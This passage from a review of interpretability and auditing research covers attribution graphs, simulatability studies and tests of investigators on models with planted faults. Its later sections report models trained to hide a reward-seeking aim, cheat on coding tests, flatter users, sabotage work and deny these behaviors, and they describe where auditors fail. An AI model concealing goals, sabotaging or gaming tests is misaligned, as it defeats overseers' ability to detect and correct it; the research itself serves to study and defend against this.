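In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were often more accurate on unfamiliar images. A circuit for recognizing crocodiles kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds. But the guarantee covers only a few edits to one set of examples. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, a neuron for water could be certified too. The method may also certify none of a model's routes to an answer when there are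 several and each run selects a different one.

### What an attribution graph holds fixed

Attention heads and feedforward blocks each do many unrelated jobs, so attribution graphs use features, which are more specific. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one prompt in four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feedforward blocks, made of features of which only a few are active at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
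2. Run the original model on the prompt and add a correction to the replacement wherever its output is wrong. Also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the running total.
3. Calculate the edges. With those quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature s to feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection on this prompt.
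4. Remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

The second step makes the graph local. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Adding the corrections makes it match the original exactly, but only on the prompt they were computed for. A different prompt has different attention patterns, so wₛₜ changes, and the old corrections no longer apply. The researchers compare this to approximating a curve near one point.

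The graph also can't explain the model's attention patterns, because it holds them fixed. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to it. An auditor could collect a thousand such graphs without learning how the model finds the word to copy.

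Combining graphs is difficult even when each one is informative. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none because the features were too specific. They usually deal with this by grouping related features by hand, but a grouping that suits one prompt may not suit another.

Another problem is that the prompts with readable graphs may not be representative. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Suppose an auditor traces 100 random prompts, can read 25 of the graphs, and finds the same mechanism in all 25. That supports a claim about prompts that give readable graphs, but the model could be doing something else on the other 75. The auditor should therefore also report the 75 graphs they couldn't read.

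### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

One part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt. The earlier feature adds a fixed pattern to the running total, and the later feature responds to a fixed pattern in it. The "virtual weight" between the features measures how closely these patterns match, and researchers can calculate it from the replacement model without running any prompt. It leaves out influence that passes through attention heads or other features, but it could help describe the model as a whole.

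Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns can't all be independent, and almost every pair has some weight between them. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight that never affects an output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the virtual weight Vₛₜ by how often the features are active together:

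adjusted weight = Vₛₜ × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

For one feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections. But the averages depend on the input distribution, so the adjusted weights do too. The method also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters.

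The approach worked best on addition. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On the first path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a "6 + 9" feature, which promoted answers ending in 5. The other paths narrowed the answer to around 92, and all the paths combined gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the same tens digit. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

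To go beyond this example, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. These plots completely describe each feature's behavior on these sums. The researchers then examined the virtual weights between features that were active on at least ten of the prompts. Most of the connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, with features for the input numbers leading to features like "6 + 9" and then to features for the sum.

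This is one of the best examples of moving from a single prompt to a general mechanism, but few tasks have inputs that can all be listed. Nobody can list every request that a model should refuse, for example. Even with addition, the researchers mislabeled features when they relied on ordinary text. They thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. The weights also belong to the replacement model, and the interventions that tested the original model used only the sum 36 + 59.

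### Reading many graphs automatically

Labeling and grouping the features of one graph can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do this, at a cost of 3 to 6 cents for a small graph. They tested it on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of the 100 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the labeling model found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. When the researchers checked the other three graphs, they found that the labeling model had missed the features in two and that the third didn't contain them.

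This is much better evidence for a general claim than the original Dallas example. The researchers knew what they were looking for, included every US state, reported the failures, and tested the features by intervention. The claim is still limited to one model and a simple type of question. For arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A language model chose the ten that seemed most interesting, and the researchers found two worth presenting. In one, the sentence described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features related to rivers were active before the model had written "Fork", perhaps because it was already planning to name a river. The researchers were looking for unusual cases, so their results don't show how often the model plans ahead.

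*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines information from different prompts before labeling anything. For each feature on each prompt, it calculates which input tokens activated the feature and which possible outputs the feature promoted. It groups two features together if they are similar in both respects, averaged over the prompts where both appear. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 10–23% for standard clustering methods. One weakness is that two features that appear together on only one prompt can get as high a similarity score as two that appear together on hundreds.

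### Splitting up the parameters

Parameters don't change from one prompt to the next, so an explanation in terms of parameters should be easier to generalize. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's parameters into many simple pieces that add up to the original parameters. They train the pieces so that, on any given input, the model gives almost the same output when all but a few are removed.

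The method also requires that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces does no harm, and it searches for the most damaging combinations during training. This matters when explanations of different prompts are combined. Suppose one prompt needs pieces A and B, while C and D have opposite effects that cancel. Removing C and D together changes nothing, so "A and B" would pass a simpler test that only removes them together. But if a second prompt needs C, the combined list is A, B and C, which gives the wrong answer on the first prompt because D is missing. The stricter test would catch this, because removing D alone does harm. If every explanation passes the stricter test, the combined list works for all of the prompts.

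Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to edit by hand how a model predicts words about emotions, which is good evidence that at least some of the pieces correspond to real parts of the model's computation. A complete account of this kind could in principle support proofs about a model's behavior on every input. But this model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest Pythia model in the copying experiments. The search for damaging combinations can also miss some, so an explanation that passes could still fail when combined with others.

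## Testing whether explanations let people predict unseen decisions

Researchers combine explanations into averages, rules and circuits so that people can learn how a model behaves in general. The most direct way to test whether someone has learned this is to have them predict what the model will do with inputs they have not seen. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen explanations can make these predictions. Unlike ExSum, which checks whether written rules predict new explanations, a simulatability test checks whether a person can predict new outputs, which are usually what an overseer cares about.

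The test has two common forms. In forward simulation, the person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

### Controls for a fair test

People can score well on such a test without learning anything from the explanations. If a loan model approves 70% of applicants, someone who always predicts "approve" will be right 70% of the time. An experienced loan officer may do better by judging each application on its merits, because the model usually makes sensible decisions. Some explanations also reveal the model's decision. LIME's output typically includes the model's predicted probability, so someone who sees it can predict the decision without understanding the model.

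Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first study with controls for all of these problems:

- The explanations that people saw were always for other inputs than the ones they had to predict.
- Each person also made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, because examples alone can teach people a lot.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test, so guessing the true answer would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes reversed the model's answer.
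- People had to answer every question. Otherwise, a method that helped with only a few easy inputs could look excellent.

The 32 participants, all students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's answers for the same new inputs again.

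The study compared LIME, anchors and three other methods. One showed a series of edits leading to a different answer. Another used a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, called prototypes. The fifth combined the other four. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to accuracy, with the same predictions grouped first by data and then by type of test.

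| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy without explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototypes' gain on counterfactual tests were statistically significant, and even these are uncertain. The 95% interval for LIME's gain ran from about 2 to 20 points, and chance alone would be expected to make one of the 20 comparisons look significant. Practice may also have helped, since the round with explanations always came second. The study is therefore stronger evidence that large, reliable benefits are rare than that any particular method works.

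One failure shows why an explanation of one input may not help with the next. The model rated a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the model's answer negative. The anchor no longer applied because its word was gone. LIME had given the three original words tiny weights, which wrongly suggested that changing them would make little difference. Only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

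The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation highly, although the data could not rule out a modest link. Developers who want to know whether explanations work should therefore test users' predictions rather than ask for their opinions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

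In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand complex things such as crossbows and tides, and lower their estimate when asked to explain one in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of something feel that they know how the parts work together.

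Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who used SHAP values to learn about a loan model. The model had seven features with a few possible values each, which allowed only 384 different applications. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online, most of them without practical knowledge of AI. They explored a table of applications with each entry colored by its SHAP value, and could load more applications or invent their own. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

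| Average rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Answering the questions did not lower the ratings, so people apparently couldn't tell how badly they were doing until they saw the results. Writing a description lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, which spent more time on it.

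Interactions between features caused some of the trouble. Participants remembered patterns such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk" and missed that gender also mattered. Some assumed that each additional dependent would push the risk in the same direction. When they found an exception, they often couldn't tell whether it was a rare case or a sign of a general rule.

The study is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't measure how much the explanations taught people, because everyone who answered the questions had seen the explanations. The online participants also spent an average of less than four minutes exploring. A risk officer with a week might do much better, but would still need to check their predictions against the model's decisions.

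### Experts who misread attribution plots

Technical training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model of people's incomes. Some used SHAP plots, and others used plots of a generalized additive model, which is much easier to read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

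The researchers had altered the data to include common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and popular.

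In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a plot of a single prediction. For plots of the whole model, the figure was 1.9%. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. An auditor who makes this mistake will misunderstand every explanation in a sample, however large the sample is.

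About half of the respondents saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they considered the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. More experienced respondents were more skeptical. Respondents who saw plots of the additive model read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP plots, which is a reason to choose a simpler model when it performs equally well. Kaur and colleagues measured how people read plots rather than how well they predicted new decisions, but someone who can't say what a number means is unlikely to predict well from it.

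### Predicting from a model's stated reasons

A language model's stated reasons are probably now the most common kind of local explanation, because anyone can get them by asking and reading them takes no technical training. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) proposed testing these reasons by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they let people predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should predict that it will also say penguins can fly, even though they can't.

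The paper measures two things:

precision = related questions where the model answers as the reader expected / related questions where the reason implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two such questions

The explanation "all birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it implies the model's answers to a wider variety of questions. It is precise only if the model gives those answers.

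In one pair of questions, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This explanation is sensible, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, when GPT-4 answered that it is not.

On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. On choosing which of two replies people would prefer, it was 85–86% for GPT-3.5 and 92–93% for GPT-4, with GPT-4 standing in for the human reader. Asking for reasons before the answer worked about as well as asking afterward. Guessing would give around 50%, and the study had no comparison group that predicted without reasons, so we can't tell how much the reasons helped.

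### Why plausible reasons can fail

Human raters also judged how plausible each reason was, and Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.01). This makes sense because a rater only checks whether the facts are right and support the answer given. Many different principles can support that answer, and they may imply different answers to the next question.

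In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and said that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, but the stated principle fits only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A reader who saw only the first answer could not have spotted the problem, because avoiding active harm is a reasonable justification for continuing.

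Rewarding a model for reasons that people like may therefore not make its reasons more predictive. It could even make matters worse if the model learned to give better-sounding reasons without changing how it decides.

### When stated reasons improve prediction

The same 2026 study added the missing comparison. It used seven sets of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models each predicted how 18 others, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, would answer a question about one case after seeing their answer about a similar one. In most of the tasks, the two cases were real records that differed in at most two details. The predictors tried with and without the stated reason, and the researchers calculated

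normalized gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized gain is the share of prediction error that the reasons correct. For example, if reasons raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they correct 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11–37%. The gain averaged 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. All five predictors were wrong after seeing between 5% and 15% of the reasons.

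The researchers also replaced each model's reasons with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, which is evidence that a model's reasons contain some information about its decisions that another model's reasons lack. But the replacement reasons still provided around nine-tenths of the gain in every family, so most of it doesn't depend on that information. Different models may weigh the facts about a patient in similar ways.

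In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's reasons and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct answers out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models acting as judges gained much more accuracy, 15 to 31 points on average, but they agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. An auditor therefore can't rely on such judges in place of testing the people who will oversee the model.

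The volunteers' notes suggest that GPT-4's reasons helped when they stated a criterion the model really applied and the next question concerned the same criterion. The reasons added little when the next question was almost the same as the original, since people could already guess the answer. When the next question changed a condition that the reason had not mentioned, people were left unsure. Some reasons made predictions worse, because a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess.

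Newer results are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), none of five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the decisions of two Qwen models better with the models' stated reasons than from the transcript alone. Reasons from versions of the Qwen models with additional training helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because those versions made confident, specific claims about their own behavior that were often wrong. The paper suggests that different tasks may explain the contrast with the positive results. That seems likely, because a conversation can change in many more ways than a patient's record, which has only a few details that can change.

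Unseen decisions are hard to predict partly because an explanation of one decision does not reveal all of a model's beliefs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would rate a pea and a dollar bill as equal in weight, the reader also needs to know its estimate of the bill's weight.

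### Whether prediction shows understanding

Hase and Bansal take successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why a model gives its outputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the objection that people may be using their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how serious this can be when language models make the predictions. They asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts, and chose the test cases so that the other model got half of them wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, a predictor given only the category names scored above 70%, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the other model. Explanations usually improved the predictions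 only a little, and helped most where the categories were hard to tell apart.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", which let the predictor classify the texts by itself. Instructions don't reliably fix this either. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs the predictor not to assume that the other model will answer correctly, but Poché and colleagues found that telling predictors to imitate the other model generally lowered their scores. They recommend also scoring an explanation that only reveals what the labels mean.

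Comparing predictions made with and without explanations answers much of this objection, since people have the same general knowledge in both conditions. But people can still predict correctly for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, everyone in the troublesome district applied through one branch, so someone who thought the branch was the cause would predict every rejection there. Hong and Roth do not claim that the reasons in their study were faithful just because they helped.

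The best reply is to choose test cases on which the rival explanations disagree. For example, an applicant from the district who applies at another branch would expose the mistake. Such a test applies Woodward's what-if account of explanation, and someone who passes it over a wide range of changes knows what the model's decisions depend on. For reliance and rule claims, an overseer seems to need no further understanding.

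To test a claim about the model's mechanism, the person should predict the results of interventions inside the model as well as its ordinary outputs. For example, the simple account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly predicts the model's normal answer, but its prediction was off by one when researchers suppressed the features for the 9, so the account is probably incomplete.

People can fail a prediction test even when they understand the model. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned, because they could not look back at the examples while predicting. An overseer at work would have notes and a calculator, so a realistic test should allow both.

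A good average score can also hide the most important failure. Someone who understood everything about the loan model except its treatment of the district would still predict about 99.3% of decisions correctly, because the district has only 1% of applicants and the model would have rejected 30% of them anyway. So the test needs extra cases from the district, or pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, with a separate score for each kind of case.

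The test also needs enough predictions. Suppose risk officers are right 70% of the time without explanations, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75%. A standard calculation gives about 1,250 predictions in each group, or 25 officers making 50 each. The bank would actually need somewhat more, because an officer who misunderstands the model will tend to repeat the same mistake.

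## Testing investigations on models with planted faults

A risk officer who predicts a loan model's decisions well may still not know about a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose an auditor reads 300 explanations and reports that the model has no serious faults. On an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the auditor is right or missed something, because there is no list of the model's actual faults to check the report against.

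Researchers therefore test investigators on models with faults that the researchers planted themselves. They often call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. A bank could run such a test as follows:

1. Train several copies of the loan model with a known fault, such as rejecting everyone from one district, and several clean copies.
2. Check that the faulty copies show the fault and the clean ones don't.
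3. Give the copies in random order to investigators who don't know what the fault is or which copies have it.
4. Let some investigators use explanation tools and others only run the model, to separate the value of the tools from the skill of the people.
5. Compare the investigators' written conclusions with the truth, counting both the faults they found and their false alarms.

Without clean copies, a test would measure how often investigators find real faults but miss their false reports, which can outnumber the true ones. Suppose investigators find the fault in 80% of faulty models and report a fault in 20% of clean ones, and that one real model in ten is faulty. Among 1,000 models, they would correctly report faults in 80 and wrongly report them in 180, so fewer than a third of their reports would be true.

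### Known and unknown cues in images

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted visual cues in models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis, or recognized dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category, such as children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if it assigned other images to that category more than 85% of the time when the cue was added, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

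The researchers compared each model's heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the faulty model scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. Those from the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an investigator who saw the tag highlighted couldn't conclude that the model relied on it. On dog images, the plain gradient matched the ideal better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Guided backpropagation scored highest for both hand models, which fits the earlier finding that it outlines objects whatever the network has learned. All the methods did poorly when the cue was a blur.

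These comparisons assume that the investigator has images with the cue and knows to look at it. Investigators found the copyright tag on the horse photographs partly because a fifth of the photographs had one. Without such images, the investigator sees only heatmaps of ordinary X-rays. For most methods, these heatmaps differed considerably between the faulty and normal models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for hands. But someone who has only one model can't see this difference, and it wouldn't reveal a tag anyway. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all.

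Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept influences the answer. Still others saw the training images that had influenced the model most. Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table shows median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

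| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people with both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model, and the researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, because people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal model whether or not they had a warning. The explanations apparently made people less sure of the faulty model, but a rating of 3 out of 5 would not have stopped a hospital from using it.

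### A language model with a hidden aim

A language model can have a fault that no single output shows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models and hide this aim. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. It can score some answers higher than people would, and a language model that learns to exploit this may behave oddly in many unrelated situations.

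*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated this model detected its aim. One of their several tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspecting the active features helped the teams succeed. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 20% to 99%.

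Anthropic later gave the same model to AI investigators, which can repeat the game many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. In one successful run, the investigator inferred from the features that the model might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

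To say that a model habitually recommends bottled water is only to make a rule claim. To win, the investigator had to explain why the model had such habits, just as one rule about repayments replaced separate findings about students, farmers and pensioners. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning mattered most for winning. The search probably helped because the training data could show what connected the odd habits that the internal features could suggest one at a time.

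A single investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. When many investigators worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the success rate was 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the investigator, so the figures may be too high for a new model. Because the game has only one model, it can't show how often an investigator would report a hidden aim in a model without one.

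### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviors

AuditBench covers many more kinds of fault. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All then received either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behavior.

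The investigator was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and finished each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Some of the success rates were:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with a helper program writing many prompts | 58.0% |
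| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply that the investigator began, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The most useful tools worked from the model's outputs alone. On models with the weaker further training, five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents, but made almost no difference if it had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors.

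Success also depended on the planted behavior. Investigators with only ordinary chat reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, since these appear in everyday answers. They also found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. Investigators with summaries of test conversations found the concern for animals 37 times and the habit of agreeing 41 times.

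Behaviors that appear only in a particular context are hardest to find by chatting. One planted behavior was skepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version of the model with this behavior, investigators found it in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Another planted behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped investigators find it. But when they had the model write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which gave them the idea of comparing how it treated people from different companies. Using this method, they succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

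An investigation counts as a success if any of its ten guesses names the planted fault, so these rates don't measure how often a reported fault is real. They also can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because every model in the set has a planted behavior. Llama's own quirks complicate the scoring, because an investigator may correctly report a problem that the researchers didn't plant.

### Evidence that investigators did not use

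Investigators often failed to reach a correct conclusion even when they had good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the attempts where investigators could have the model continue plain text, they never tried it. The same technique gave the best results when a helper program wrote the prompts.

Investigators also misread what they saw. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but investigators mostly asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of setting an impossible problem. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for flattery. Recognizing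 evidence for a fault that somebody has already named is easier than thinking of the fault.

A tool can also distract investigators from methods that would have worked. Investigators with conversation summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those without. Half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas they had read there, such as whether the model had a goal of preserving itself. Altering models' activity to encourage honesty led some to report faults they didn't have, and investigators followed these false leads.

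Evidence can also be lost when it is summarized. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it, and two were clean. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

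The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one sabotaging model. The auditor had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on single conversations, but its overall reports left these findings out. As with the loan model's district, a few alarming cases had almost no effect on the average, probably because here all five models misbehaved erratically in many other conversations. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

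The result shows that open sabotage is detectable, but two clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 50%, an auditor would have a one in four chance of raising no false alarms on two clean models. The researcher also had some suspicions about the clean models, but put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each.

### Recovering a planted decision rule

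An investigator who names a fault may still not know exactly when it occurs. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models, each trained to follow its own decision rule, such as one for whether to buy a car. Each model received ten facts, and its rule used one to four of them. An investigator saw ten decisions, with or without explanations, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict 90 more.

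Some of the models had also learned to state true reasons for their decisions, and others to state false ones. This control is important, because an investigator who can learn the rule by asking doesn't need to look inside the model. Zhong and colleagues prove that the gain in the best possible accuracy from a tool satisfies

gain ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information about the model's answers that the tool adds to the decisions and stated reasons already seen. If the reasons reveal the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

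| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Models trained without reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, a feature attribution method, helped in every column. Stated reasons helped most when they were true and hurt slightly when they were false, but an overseer usually can't tell whether a model's stated reasons are true. The gains were small for rules that used four facts, where every method was right only 57–61% of the time. Yet relevance patching was much better than the ten decisions alone at identifying which four facts mattered, scoring 57% compared with 34% on a scale that penalizes both missing and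 extra facts. This suggests that attributions of single decisions support a reliance claim better than a rule claim, because a rule claim also requires the exact thresholds and combinations.

The researchers then examined why other tools failed. With relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in a fact's score depended on whether the rule used that fact. The logit lens translates internal activity into likely next words. With it, this share was 2%, while 47% of the variation depended on which fact it was. The logit lens mostly showed which facts were in the model's input, which is much less useful than showing which ones the model used.

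### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

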